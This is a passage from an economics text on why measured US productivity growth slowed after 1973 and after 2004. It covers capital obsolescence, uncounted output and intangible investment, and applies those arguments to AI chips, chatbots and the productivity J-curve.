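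That is a drop of more than a quarter in four years, or nearly 8 percent a year. If usable capital had shrunk that fast relative to the official figures, and capital earned a quarter of all income, the error would have lowered measured TFP growth by nearly 2 percentage points a year. TFP growth in nonfarm business fell by about 1.8 points between 1948–73 and 1973–79. Baily concluded that the movement in *q* was more than enough to explain the slowdown.

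He also had a good argument against the idea that invention had stopped. If better machines had stopped arriving, the old ones would have stayed competitive for longer, and investors should have valued the firms that owned them more highly, but investors valued those firms less. Sudden obsolescence fits the fall in both productivity and market value.

But *q* can fall for many reasons. Lawrence Summers, whose estimates Baily used, blamed taxes. Bosworth points out that *q* had also risen for a decade after 1955 without a matching unexpected change in the residual. And a machine can lose most of its resale value while producing as much as before, because its owner may expect to replace it sooner or may earn less from it after paying for fuel. Growth accounting overstates capital input only when the machine's output is lost because it stands idle or is scrapped. Bosworth thought that an oil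 shock mostly lowered the value of machines without reducing what they produced.

Robert Gordon gave the example of airlines in his comments on Baily's paper. The Boeing 707 could not take more efficient engines, so it fell in value and airlines withdrew it, but they modified the DC-8 and kept flying it. Obsolescence was clearly real, yet growth in the industry's output per hour did not slow significantly.

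### The same market values, used differently

Berndt and Fuss (1982), in *Productivity Measurement Using Capital Asset Valuation to Adjust for Variations in Utilization*, also started from *q*, but they adjusted the weight given to capital rather than its quantity. A firm with more plant than it needs gains little from another machine, so growth in its capital should count for little in the accounts. They used *q* to measure what an extra machine was worth to its owner relative to what it cost.

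In manufacturing, *q* was 1.10 in 1973 and 0.68 in 1977. Between those years the capital stock grew 14 percent and labour input fell by almost 3 percent. Giving less weight to the fast-growing input lowers the growth of total input, which raises the residual. The effect on TFP growth, in percent per year, was as follows:

| US manufacturing | 1958–65 | 1965–73 | 1973–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
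| Adjusted with *q* | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The fall after 1973 shrinks from 0.46 points to 0.23, so Berndt and Fuss attributed half of the measured decline to lower use of capacity. This supports Baily less than it seems to. About two thirds of the change comes from lowering the figures for the years before 1973, when *q* was mostly above 1 and the usual method gave capital too little weight. The adjusted figure for 1973–77 is still very low. The larger fall, in either row, came around 1965, and Berndt and Fuss noted that this was awkward for anyone who blamed the energy crisis. They also thought that *q* reflected idle capacity, which, unlike obsolete machines, returns to use when demand recovers.

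### Looking for the missing machines

If firms had thrown out a lot of equipment early, other records should show it. Bosworth checked three of them.

He first compared the capital that manufacturers reported owning in Census Bureau surveys with the capital stock that statisticians had calculated from past investment. The reported figure was 105.4 percent of the calculated one in 1967–69 and 103.4 percent in 1974–76. The ratio fell, as Baily's argument requires, but an error of 2 percent in the capital stock is far too small to matter.

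The estimate for shift work was similar. The share of factory workers on late shifts rose from about 22 percent in the early 1960s to 28 percent in 1972–75, then stopped rising. Had it continued to rise, machines would have run for more hours. Bosworth estimated that the end of the rise reduced labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The third check gave Baily's explanation more support. Bosworth estimated the relationship between capital stock and manufacturing capacity in 1955–67 and projected it forward. By 1980 the capital stock implied 24 percent more capacity than firms reported in surveys. Equipment for controlling pollution and protecting workers accounts for about 7 points of that gap, since it adds to the capital stock without adding to output. That leaves 10 to 15 percent of capacity unexplained. Bosworth was wary of the result because he had found only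 a weak link between capital and capacity in an earlier study of individual industries. He called the evidence as a whole ambiguous.

If expensive energy had made old equipment obsolete, buyers should have paid less for it second-hand. Hulten and colleagues checked this using nearly 7,500 auction prices for five kinds of construction equipment, including bulldozer-type tractors and road graders, and four kinds of machine tools, such as lathes and grinders. The construction equipment sales ran from 1968 to 1982 and the machine tool sales from 1954 to 1983. For each kind, they corrected for inflation, estimated how price fell with age, and tested whether the whole price-age curve had shifted after 1973.

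Baily's argument implies that prices should have fallen more for construction equipment than for machine tools, because construction equipment burns far more fuel. The pattern was close to the reverse. Prices shifted up for four of the five kinds of construction equipment, and the downward shift for the fifth, backhoes, was too small to distinguish from chance. Prices fell for three of the four kinds of machine tool.

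According to the paper, a fall in price would not have confirmed Baily's hypothesis, since a machine can lose value and still run all day. A rise is harder to reconcile with it, because few buyers would pay more for a machine they intended to use less. One possible explanation for a rise is that firms put off buying new equipment until they knew what energy would cost, and meanwhile worked their old equipment harder. If so, the official figures for capital services are too low for those years.

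The sample has gaps. Tractors and lathes are general-purpose goods with a ready market, but steel mills are not auctioned in the same way. Machines already scrapped could not appear in auction records, so the worst cases may be missing. Even so, this is the most direct evidence anyone collected on the question, and it counts against obsolescence as a general cause.

### How large the error could have been

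Berndt and David Wood estimated the effect of energy prices without using the stock market. In their model, a firm chooses how much energy a machine will need when it buys the machine and cannot change this later. When energy prices rise, the firm shifts work from machines that use a lot of energy to more efficient ones. Hulten and colleagues report their estimate that the effective capital of American manufacturing fell by 2.1 percent a year relative to the recorded stock in 1973–81.

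With a capital share of one third, overstating capital growth by 2.1 points a year would lower measured TFP growth by 2.1 × 1/3, or about 0.7 points a year. That is nearly half of the fall in TFP growth in nonfarm business after 1973, which would make mismeasured capital one of the larger single causes. But the figure assumes that shops, offices and warehouses lost as much usable capital as factories did, even though they use much less energy.

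The correction is smaller for manufacturing alone. Accounts that include energy and materials as inputs put capital's share of costs at 0.14 in 1973–81. With that share, Hulten and colleagues estimated a correction of 0.3 percentage points a year. Measured TFP growth in manufacturing had fallen by 1.65 points, from 1.34 percent a year to minus 0.31, so the correction accounts for less than a fifth of the decline. Berndt, reviewing this work in 1990, called the results "only modest" and wrote that the usual method might have overstated the manufacturing slowdown by as much as 20 percent. The figure for Britain was less than half that.

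The estimates are also volatile. Berndt and Wood's measure fell 29 percent between 1973 and 1974, but in 1978 it was only 5 percent below its 1973 level. Most of the drop was a temporary response to a price spike.

Later history also weakens Baily's argument. Obsolescence lowers measured TFP growth only while the gap between recorded and usable capital widens. Once the old machines reach the end of their official lives and drop out of the figures, the gap closes and measured growth should exceed true growth for a while. That fits the recovery in manufacturing after 1979 but not the 14-year decline in the rest of nonfarm business, because the oil shocks cannot have kept making shops' and builders' equipment obsolete for that long. Mismeasured capital probably explains a modest part of the slowdown in manufacturing, perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point a year, and very little elsewhere.

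### Computers that firms retire in working order

The error for computers was in the opposite direction. Whelan (2002) argued in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that the official American figures understated the computer stock for growth accounting, because they measured what computers were worth rather than what they could do.

His example is a light bulb that lasts exactly ten years. A firm that buys one bulb a year owns ten bulbs, all giving full light. But a nine-year-old bulb is worth little because it has only a year left. If each bulb loses a tenth of its original price every year, the ten together are worth as much as 5.5 new ones. Economists call the ten bulbs the productive stock and the 5.5 the wealth stock, and TFP calculations should use only the productive stock.

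Computers behave like the bulbs because firms discard them while they still work. Whelan attributes this to the cost of support, such as technicians and maintenance, which is roughly the same each year whatever the machine's age. Suppose a $1,000 computer costs $150 a year to support. As better models arrive, the firm moves staff and work to them, and the old machine earns less. Once it earns less than $150 a year, the firm switches it off. Buyers expect this, so the price of a used computer falls faster than its usefulness.

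The price evidence fits this account well. The official depreciation rate for mainframes was 30 percent a year, even after adjustment for the better quality of new models, compared with 8 percent for aircraft and 18 percent for trucks. Yet the studies behind the computer figures covered IBM machines, which came with a contract for IBM to repair any wear. When Whelan fitted his model to the prices, the best fit for mainframes was zero physical decay.

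Whelan's productive stocks for 1997 were 24 percent larger than the official ones for storage devices, 44 percent larger for personal computers and 72 percent larger for mainframes. The two sets grew at almost the same rate in the 1990s, so the difference to growth accounting comes from the weights. A larger stock with a similar rental cost per unit earns a larger share of income. Computers contributed 0.82 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–98 by Whelan's method and 0.57 by the usual one. Both calculations use the same output figures, so the additional quarter of a point comes out of measured TFP growth, which had included the contribution of machines that statisticians wrote off too early.

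### AI chips

Accounting for AI hardware requires the same two judgements, about how long a chip stays useful and how much better each new generation is. Companies disagree on the first. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These periods are for company accounts, and the national accounts use separate estimates, but the disagreement shows that even the owners are uncertain how long the hardware stays useful.

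Whelan's reasoning applies directly to AI chips. Running a chip takes electricity, cooling and data-centre space, so a working chip is worth replacing once a newer one earns enough more from the same power supply. How soon that happens depends on the price of power and how fast chip design improves, both of which change. A statistician who fixes a service life in advance can therefore mismeasure the capital stock, as the one who recorded 1,000 machines did.

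An error in the assumed service life has little effect on measured capital growth while investment is growing steadily. Suppose firms double their purchases of AI chips every year and use each chip for three years, but the official figures assume six. The recorded stock is then 12.5 percent too large every year, and because the error is constant, recorded growth is correct. If purchases then level off, the true stock stops growing after two years, while the recorded stock keeps rising for five, until it is twice the true one. Over those five years, recorded growth of the chip stock is too high by an average of about 12 points a year. If income from AI chips were 1 percent of national income, measured TFP growth would be about 0.1 points a year too low just after the boom, when people would be asking whether the spending had paid off.

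A sudden advance in chips could have a similar effect. If a new design led firms to switch off a fifth of their older chips at once, while the official stock still counted them, measured TFP growth that year would be too low by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points.

Errors in prices work differently. Since 1985 American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality. They use features such as speed to estimate how much of the price difference between two models reflects better performance. If a new chip does four times the work of the old one for the same price, they should count it as four of the old chips. If they count it as only two, they understate real investment and the growth of the capital stock.

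The effect on TFP depends on where the chips are made. Suppose the stock of AI chips truly grows 50 percent a year but the official figure is 30 percent. If the chips' income share is 1 percent, the measured contribution of capital is 0.2 percentage points too low and the residual is 0.2 points too high. If the country imports all its chips, the residual is overstated by that full amount, because GDP includes the chips as investment and subtracts them as imports, so the price error cancels out of output. If the country makes the chips itself, the same error also lowers recorded output growth. With chip production at 1 percent of output, the two errors would roughly offset.

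Adjusting for quality can lead statisticians to count the same quality difference twice, an error Whelan describes for computers. If an old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one, it will sell used for about a quarter of the new chip's price, mainly because of that difference. Statisticians have already allowed for this by recording the old chip as one unit and the new one as four. If they also write the old chip down by three quarters because of its resale price, they count it as a sixteenth of a new chip. The measured capital stock is then too small, and part of the chips' contribution is counted as TFP.

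Firms rent out AI chips by the hour, which makes their obsolescence easier to measure than that of the lathes and tractors of the 1970s. A resale price reflects both what a machine earns now and how long buyers expect it to last, and this mixing undermined the stock-market evidence on both sides. The hourly rent of a three-year-old chip, combined with the share of hours it is rented, is much closer to what growth accounting needs. Researchers who collected both figures for successive generations of chips could observe obsolescence as it happened, instead of inferring it from share prices several years later.

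## Whether output went uncounted after 1973

American firms may have produced more after 1973 than statisticians recorded. The idea was attractive in the 1980s, when banks, shops and offices were installing many computers but official figures showed almost no gain in their productivity.

### How a price index turns improvement into inflation

Statisticians can measure what people spend much more accurately than what they get for it. Suppose a company replaces a $1,000 machine with one that costs $1,100 and does 10 percent more work, and sells as many as before. Buyers are paying the same price per unit of work, so real output has risen 10 percent. A statistician who ignores the improvement will record 10 percent inflation and no growth.

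This mistake would be very large for computers. Baily and Gordon compare an IBM mainframe introduced in 1960 with one introduced in 1984. Each cost about $0.5 million, but the later machine had 1,452 times the calculating power. A price index that compared only the prices of the machines would show no change over those 24 years, even though the price of a calculation fell by about 26 percent a year.

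Price indexes can also miss a fall in price when buyers switch products. *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, Zvi Griliches's 1994 presidential address to the American Economic Association (reprinted in Griliches 1998), describes this happening with medicines. A generic drug typically entered the market at half the price of the original brand and took between half and three quarters of the sales. Statisticians treated the two as separate products, so the index did not fall. If patients buy 100 packs at $10 and then switch to a $5 generic for half of the packs, spending drops from $1,000 to $750, and the figures show a 25 percent fall in output although patients take as many pills as before.

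Some services have no usable price. American statisticians estimated banks' output from the number of people they employed, so measured growth in output per worker would be about zero even if banks became more productive.

### Errors that could explain a slowdown

Baily and Gordon argue that a measurement error can help explain the slowdown only if it grew after 1973, since a constant error cancels out of comparisons between periods. The error must also affect final output, which is what households, governments and foreign customers buy, plus what firms buy as investment.

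Railway freight shows why the second condition matters. Other firms buy nearly all of it. If statisticians understate the growth of freight, railways look less productive, but their customers look more productive because they seem to use less freight for the same output. The two errors cancel in the national total. For air travel they cancel only in part, because many passengers are consumers.

Baily and Gordon sorted measurement errors into four groups, by whether they reached final output and whether they grew after 1973. Only an error that did both can explain any of the national slowdown. An error that reached final output but stayed the same size understated growth equally before and after 1973. An error confined to goods that firms sell to each other can create a false slowdown in one industry if it grew. If it did not grow, it misstates that industry's growth by the same amount in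 both periods.

The test can be written as a small formula. If a product makes up a share *s* of final output and statisticians understate its growth by *e* points a year, they understate national output growth by *s* × *e*. With 0 marking the years before 1973 and 1 the years after, the error's contribution to the slowdown is

*s*₁*e*₁ − *s*₀*e*₀

Measurement error can contribute to a slowdown in measured productivity growth even when statisticians' methods get no worse, if people spend a larger share of their money on things that were always hard to measure.

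### Computers, buildings, banks, shops and airlines

In the mid-1980s, American statisticians adopted a quality-adjusted price index for computers. It falls by 14 percent a year over 1969–87, whereas the earlier accounts had assumed that computer prices did not change. In a comment printed with the paper, Nordhaus calculated that computers accounted for two thirds of the recovery in manufacturing productivity after 1979. Denison objected that the new index measured computers by what they could do, while the accounts measured other goods by what they cost to make. Baily and Gordon agreed that this was inconsistent, but they wanted statisticians to measure the other goods by what they could do as well. Communications equipment, the largest category of equipment that firms bought, had no official price index.

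Gordon collected more than 25,000 prices for durable goods from sources such as the Sears catalogue. His price index for business equipment rose 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the official one over 1947–83. Correcting this very large error in both periods adds 0.23 points a year to output growth before 1973 and 0.26 after, so it explains almost none of the slowdown in output. It explains about 0.1 points of the slowdown in TFP, through its effect on the capital stock.

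The computer index also caused an error in the opposite direction. The accounts valued every year's computers at 1982 prices, which were far above 1988 prices, and so gave the fast-growing computer industry too much weight. Baily and Gordon estimated that this overstated real output growth in the year to mid-1988 by 0.8 points.

Construction had the least believable figures. Official output per hour fell by almost 40 percent between 1967 and 1987. Yet builders handled 15 percent more materials per hour in 1986 than in 1967, and in Canada, where statisticians priced about 100 components of typical buildings, output per worker rose by about a fifth. The official deflators implied that a square foot of building was no better in 1986 than in 1929, even though the share of new houses with central air conditioning rose from 29 percent in 1967 to 72 percent by the 1980s.

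An upward bias of about 0.9 percent a year in the deflator would remove the decline, and Baily and Gordon thought the bias was probably at least that large. But they saw no good reason to think most of it began in 1967. Paul Pieper, who had recalculated the deflators, put the bias at 0.3 points a year in 1963–72 and 0.8 points in 1972–82. Even if new buildings were a tenth of all output, that increase would account for only 0.05 points of the slowdown. Nordhaus was less convinced that there was any bias. He thought Baily and Gordon's paper dismissed the official figures mainly because the figures were hard to believe.

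Output was more likely to have gone uncounted in finance. Bank staff processed 265 cheques per hour in 1971 and 825 in 1986, a gain of 7.6 percent a year, but official bank productivity figures could not reflect any of it. Statisticians also deflated medical insurance by the cost of medical care, so insurers seemed to produce less whenever doctors raised their fees.

Baily and Gordon's rough guess was that official figures understated annual growth in finance, insurance and real estate by 1.1 percentage points before 1973 and 2.3 points after. The sector produced about a tenth of business output, so if households had bought everything it sold, the increase in the understatement would explain roughly 0.15 points of the slowdown. Firms bought much of it, so the actual contribution is smaller.

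The official figures for shops leave out convenience, but this omission doesn't fit the timing of the slowdown. The average American supermarket carried 2,200 items in 1950, 7,000 in 1967 and about 17,500 in 1985, and many more supermarkets were opening on Sundays. More choice and longer hours save shoppers time but take more staff, so they can lower recorded output per hour. However, the number of items grew by about 7 percent a year before 1967 and 5 percent a year after, and Sunday opening also spread faster in the earlier years.

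Nordhaus doubted that the gain was so large. He went to his local grocery, found that breakfast cereal filled about 5 percent of the shelves, and asked how much worse off anyone would be with half as many brands. Some services had also got worse without statisticians noticing, as when petrol stations stopped cleaning windscreens and doctors stopped making house calls.

Air travel meets both parts of the test. The official deflator left out discount fares, so it almost tripled between 1972 and 1986, while the price passengers paid per mile rose by about 60 percent. Output per airline employee fell slightly over those years when calculated with that deflator, but rose by 3.9 percent a year when measured in passenger-miles.

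### How much output was missing

Business services and air travel bought by consumers made up 4.1 percent of national output. Baily and Gordon assumed that the error in measuring them could have grown by at most 3 points a year, which would account for at most about 0.12 points of the slowdown (0.041 × 3). They guessed that further research might raise this to 0.2.

Baily and Gordon's headline figure, about 0.5 points of the 1.6-point slowdown, is larger because it also includes changes in the quality of labour. Changes in the age, sex and schooling of the workforce contributed perhaps 0.2 points, and falling test scores among school leavers another 0.1. Nordhaus called this part fragile because two of the three studies of labour quality that Baily and Gordon reviewed had found little or no effect. Uncounted output alone explains only about an eighth of the slowdown, even on the generous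 estimate.

When Baily and Gordon left out services, finance, construction and transport, growth in output per hour in the remaining industries still slowed from 3.37 percent a year in 1948–73 to 1.86 percent in 1973–87. Measurement problems in the excluded industries cannot explain a slowdown in mining, electricity and manufacturing of food and textiles. After 1979, however, output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year in the remaining industries and 1.3 percent in business as a whole, so some of the recovery may have gone unrecorded.

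Griliches was more doubtful that anyone could know. He divided the economy into industries whose output statisticians could measure reasonably well, such as farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities, and those whose output they could not, such as construction, trade, finance, other services and government. The first group's share of output fell from 48.7 percent in 1947 to 30.9 percent in 1990. In 1992 the second group, together with consumers and government agencies, bought 77 percent of all computers, so any benefits would have been largely invisible in the statistics.

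The hard-to-measure share was about nine percentage points larger after 1973 than before. If statisticians had always understated growth in those industries by 1 point a year, then by the formula the shift would add about 0.09 points to the measured slowdown. To explain the whole slowdown, the understatement would have to be nearly 18 points a year, which is absurd. Mismeasurement could therefore fully account for the slowdown only if the error within these industries also grew, perhaps because computers were improving services in ways that no deflator captured. Griliches believed that such gains were real, but he did not show that they were large enough, and he concluded that the data could not settle what caused the slowdown.

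### The same argument after 2004

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and fell again around 2004. Output per hour in business grew by about 3.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent a year in 2004–15. Several economists suggested that the second slowdown was an illusion because the statistics missed much of the benefit people got from smartphones, free maps and free video.

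Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf applied essentially the same test in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They compared official price indexes for information technology with indexes built from independent research and, for software and specialised equipment, from their own assumptions. The table gives annual price changes in percent.

| | Official, 1995–2004 | Alternative, 1995–2004 | Official, 2004–14 | Alternative, 2004–14 |
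|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | −19.3 | −27.3 | −6.6 | −18.6 |
| Communications equipment | −5.4 | −11.2 | −2.7 | −10.3 |
| Software | −1.1 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| All information technology | −6.1 | −11.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The error for computers grew from 8 points a year to 12. From 2010 the official index for personal computers fell no faster than their average price, as if they had stopped improving. But the import share of computers rose from 50 to 90 percent, and price errors on imported machines, like those on imported AI chips, largely cancel out of GDP, so *s* in the formula fell by more than *e* rose.

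Correcting the prices and counting some investment in training and reorganisation that the accounts leave out raised measured labour productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and by 0.2 in 2004–14, which made the slowdown 0.3 points larger. Adjustments for globalisation, fracking, online shopping and faster internet connections offset about 0.2 points of that increase. The slowdown in TFP hardly changed, because corrected prices for investment goods raise measured capital as well as measured output.

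Byrne and colleagues were less sure about the later years than the earlier ones, because software and specialised equipment, whose prices are hardest to observe, had grown to 68 percent of investment in information technology.

Free online services raise the question of what GDP should measure. When advertising funds a service, as it does at Google and Facebook, national accountants treat the service as something advertisers buy and record no household consumption. Byrne and colleagues defend this with the example of a parent who buys a football and combines it with an hour of leisure to produce a game with the children. The ball belongs in GDP and the game does not, however much the family enjoys it. Watching free videos is similar, since viewers mainly spend their time.

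By one estimate, free digital services added about $25 billion a year to Americans' well-being in 2002–11, equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of annual business output growth. Even if GDP included all of that, and none of it had existed before 2004, it would account for only about a sixth of the slowdown after 2004. Some economists have proposed counting ad-funded services as household consumption, valued at what they cost to produce. This would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5 percent but change its growth rate by less than 0.01 points a year, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

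Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of a country's slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology it used or made. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, heavy users should have slowed most. He also checked estimates of what the new services were worth to users, the growth of the technology industries, and whether pay had risen relative to recorded output, and found no sign of a large enough error in any of them. He estimated that uncounted output would have had to reach about $9,200 per American per year to explain the slowdown.

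*What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) traced 80 percent of that slowdown to manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade. Statisticians measure output comparatively well in these industries, which also suggests that uncounted output was not the main cause.

### Free and paid chatbots

The same test applies to AI, whose products are new and may be improving faster than a price index can capture. Sytsma notes that GDP largely omits the value people get from free chatbots, as it does for search engines and social media. The omitted value grows as more people use chatbots. Under existing rules, though, most of it falls outside GDP, so leaving it out limits GDP as a measure of well-being but is not an error in measuring market output.

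The rules give odd results for chatbots, because whether their output counts depends on who pays. If users pay a subscription, consumption rises by the amount they pay. If advertisers pay, household consumption does not change. If a charity ran the same service for free, its output would count as household consumption, as Wikipedia's does. If a company gives its chatbot away and covers the cost with investors' money, its staff and computers count as inputs but the service adds nothing to output, which lowers measured TFP.

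Suppose that an economy produces $25 trillion a year and that 100 million people use a free chatbot worth $20 a month to each of them. The chatbot's uncounted value is $24 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of output. If all of that value appeared within two years, counting it would raise growth by about 0.05 points a year for those two years and by nothing after that. To lower measured growth by half a point every year for a decade, the uncounted value would have to reach about 5 percent of output by the end, or $12,500 a year for each user.

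Flat-rate subscriptions are part of final output, so errors in measuring their prices affect GDP. If a chatbot improves while its monthly fee stays the same, the correct price index falls. Suppose subscriptions are 0.1 percent of output and the service gets 50 percent better every year. A statistician who records only the fee would understate real GDP growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and by more as subscriptions' share of output rises.

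Test results might help with the adjustment. For microprocessors, Byrne and colleagues report that a price index based on how fast chips ran users' tasks fell over 20 percentage points a year faster than one based on technical features. Researchers constantly test AI systems, so scores are plentiful. But a model that solves harder mathematics problems than the last one is no more useful to someone who wants a recipe, so a statistician would have to decide how much of the improvement people were paying for.

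### AI as an input to other firms

Firms often pay for AI according to how much text a model processes. When developers replace their models quickly, a price index can miss the savings, as it did with generic drugs. Suppose a firm pays $10 for a batch of work, and a new model then does the same batch equally well for $2. If statisticians follow the old model's price until the firm switches and the new model's price afterwards, they never record the 80 percent price drop. The firm's spending falls by 80 percent, and so does measured AI output. The error grows with the size of the industry and how quickly models change.

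Whether the error reaches GDP depends on the customer. If a law firm buys the AI service, the developer's understated output is matched by the law firm's understated input, and GDP is right, as with railway freight. But the developer looks less productive than it is and the law firm looks more productive than it is, which could mislead anyone looking for the effects of AI in industry figures. Sales to consumers, governments and foreign customers are final output, so the error does not cancel there. A country that exports a lot of AI services would understate its own growth, the reverse of what happened when the United States came to import its computers.

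### Services that statisticians measure by their cost

Even if statisticians measure the price of AI correctly, they may mismeasure the law firm's output. If AI lets the firm do the same work in half the hours, and statisticians estimate its output from hours or wages, recorded output also falls by half and measured productivity does not change.

Software is the clearest case. The American national accounts have included it as investment since 1999, so errors in measuring it affect GDP. Byrne and colleagues report that statisticians could not observe a price for software that firms wrote themselves or had custom-made, so they deflated it using a mixture of input costs and the price of packaged software. Suppose a company's programmers need $1 million to write a system, and with AI they write the same system for $500,000. With a deflator based only on pay, real investment appears to have halved,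 and the error grows as AI gets better at programming. Including the price of packaged software corrects only part of this error, and only if that price index captures the gains from AI.

Byrne and colleagues calculated that if software prices had fallen 5 percent a year faster than the official figures after 2004, labour productivity growth would have been about 0.1 points a year higher. By the same proportion, a gap of 20 percent a year would add about 0.4 points. The effect on TFP would be much smaller, because firms use the uncounted software as capital. Companies also spend money on retraining staff and reorganising work around AI, and the accounts do not record most of this spending as investment.

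Consumer services are a larger part of the economy, and an error in measuring their output directly affects the residual. Griliches counted medical, insurance, legal, entertainment and education services as 23 percent of consumer spending, which was 68 percent of GDP. If AI made these services 1 percent better each year, for example through more accurate diagnoses, and their deflators did not capture the improvement, measured growth would be too low by 0.68 × 0.23 × 1, or about 0.16 percentage points a year. That is about as much as Baily and Gordon could attribute to uncounted output after 1973.

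## Why a new technology can lower measured productivity at first

Firms also produce things for their own use, and the national accounts leave most of these out. When a company trains its clerks to use computers, or pays managers to redesign how orders move through the office, statisticians record the hours but not the better-trained staff or the better-organised company. Economists call such spending intangible investment. Some argue that American firms did a great deal of it after 1973 because information technology was arriving, and that the slowdown was therefore an early effect of technical progress.

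Their theory offers an explanation for what economists call the Solow paradox. Robert Solow, one of the founders of growth accounting, wrote in the New York Times Book Review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted by Reed College). Productivity growth had fallen while computers spread, which is more puzzling than if it had only failed to rise.

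### Learning to use new equipment

In *1974*, Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1996) proposed that information technology caused three changes that began at about the same time: faster technical progress in making equipment, a sharp rise in income inequality, and slower productivity growth. In their model, firms choose when to adopt new equipment and need skilled workers to learn how to run it. Demand for those workers raises their relative pay. The hours they spend learning count as labour input but add nothing to recorded output, so measured productivity growth falls until firms have learned enough. Greenwood and Yorukoglu also found that falling equipment prices had coincided with slow productivity growth during the industrial revolutions in Britain and the United States. Greenwood considers whether 1974 began another industrial revolution in *The Third Industrial Revolution*.

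In *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?*, Hornstein and Krusell (1996) tried to estimate how large the effect could be. They used Gordon's price data for durable goods, in which the price of business equipment, relative to the price of services and nondurable consumer goods, fell by 2.9 percent a year before 1973 and about 3.5 percent a year afterwards. They took the faster fall as a sign that equipment was improving faster.

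In their model, all investment goes into new plants. A new plant starts at 80 percent of its full efficiency and closes 30 percent of the remaining gap each year, a pace they based on a study of real plants. When equipment improves faster, more workers move to new plants, which lowers average experience and measured TFP growth. But measured TFP growth falls by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and output growth does not slow.

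The model produced a noticeable slump only when Hornstein and Krusell added what they called a compatibility problem. They assumed that the new equipment differed so much from the old that workers' existing skills were less useful, and that a new plant started at 60 percent of its full efficiency. Measured TFP growth then fell by more than a percentage point, but the slowdown lasted no more than five years.

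They also used these assumptions to adjust American data. Without an allowance for learning, TFP growth in the private sector fell from 1.3 percent a year in 1954–73 to −0.5 percent in 1973–79. With it, growth fell from 1.4 percent to 0.2 percent, so learning accounts for about a third of the fall. But this result depends on their assumption that new equipment became much harder to learn to use in 1973, which they could not measure. They called their findings suggestive but not conclusive.

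Bessen (2003), in *Technology Adoption Costs and Productivity Growth*, estimated adoption costs from data on manufacturers. Official TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 1.52 percent a year in 1949–73 to 1.13 percent in 1974–88. Correcting for adoption costs raised the later figure to 1.45 or 1.76 percent, depending on the data set, and he concluded that any slowdown had been "brief at most". But if adoption costs were also rising in the 1950s and 1960s, the official figure for 1949–73 is too low as well, and correcting it would restore some of the slowdown. His estimates also leave out the industries that stagnated longest, which were outside manufacturing.

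### Factories and the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on one storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

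The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Two decades later they provided about half, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. David thought computers might take as long to raise productivity, because offices designed for paper would have to change as much as factories designed for steam had.

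This history explains why the gains from a new technology take decades to arrive, but not why productivity growth would fall in the meantime. A technology that few firms use, or that firms use badly, should leave the growth rate roughly where it was. For growth to fall, firms have to divert a growing amount of work from recorded output to something statisticians do not count.

### The productivity J-curve

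*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds this diverted work to growth accounting. It covers general purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computers. Firms across the economy use these technologies, which keep improving and prompt further inventions. Firms must change how they work to benefit from them, and most of the spending on those changes is unrecorded.

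Let *v* be unrecorded investment as a share of output and *i* its growth rate. Total output then grows faster than recorded output by about *v* × *i*. Past spending of this kind has left firms with a stock of unrecorded capital, such as trained staff and better procedures. Let *c* be the share of income that this capital earns and *u* its growth rate. Total input then grows faster than recorded input by about *c* × *u*. The gap between measured TFP growth *a* and true growth *a\** is therefore

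*a* − *a\** = *c* × *u* − *v* × *i*

When a technology is new, unrecorded spending grows quickly, but the stock is small and earns little, so *v* × *i* is the larger term and measured growth is too low. Later the spending levels off, so *i* falls towards zero while the stock is still growing, and measured growth is too high. In the long run, spending and stock grow at the same rate, the two terms roughly cancel, and the error disappears, although firms may still be spending a great deal. The productivity J-curve is named after the path of this error, which goes down and then up.

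Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units a year with hours and machines that never change. Firms then take some staff off production to reorganise around a new technology. Each unit of output they give up creates one unit of unrecorded capital, which does not wear out and adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Output given up | Unrecorded capital at start of year | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth, percent |
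|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 980 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 964 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 972 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | +2.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 120 | 1,024 | +2.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 120 | 1,024 | 0.0 |

In year 2, firms give up 40 units and gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 units from the previous year's work, so recorded output is 964. True TFP growth is zero in every year, because all the extra output is a return on investment. But an economist at the end of year 2 would find that TFP had fallen 3.6 percent since year 0. At the end of year 5, the economist would find that it had risen 6.2 percent since year 2, and might attribute the rise to an invention in year 3. Measured growth turns positive in year 3, while firms are still spending at the peak rate, because the error in measured growth depends on the change in spending, not its level.

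### Estimates for R&D, hardware and software

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe this spending, so they inferred it from share prices. If a firm's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they attributed the difference to unrecorded capital built at the same time. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and two others found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4.

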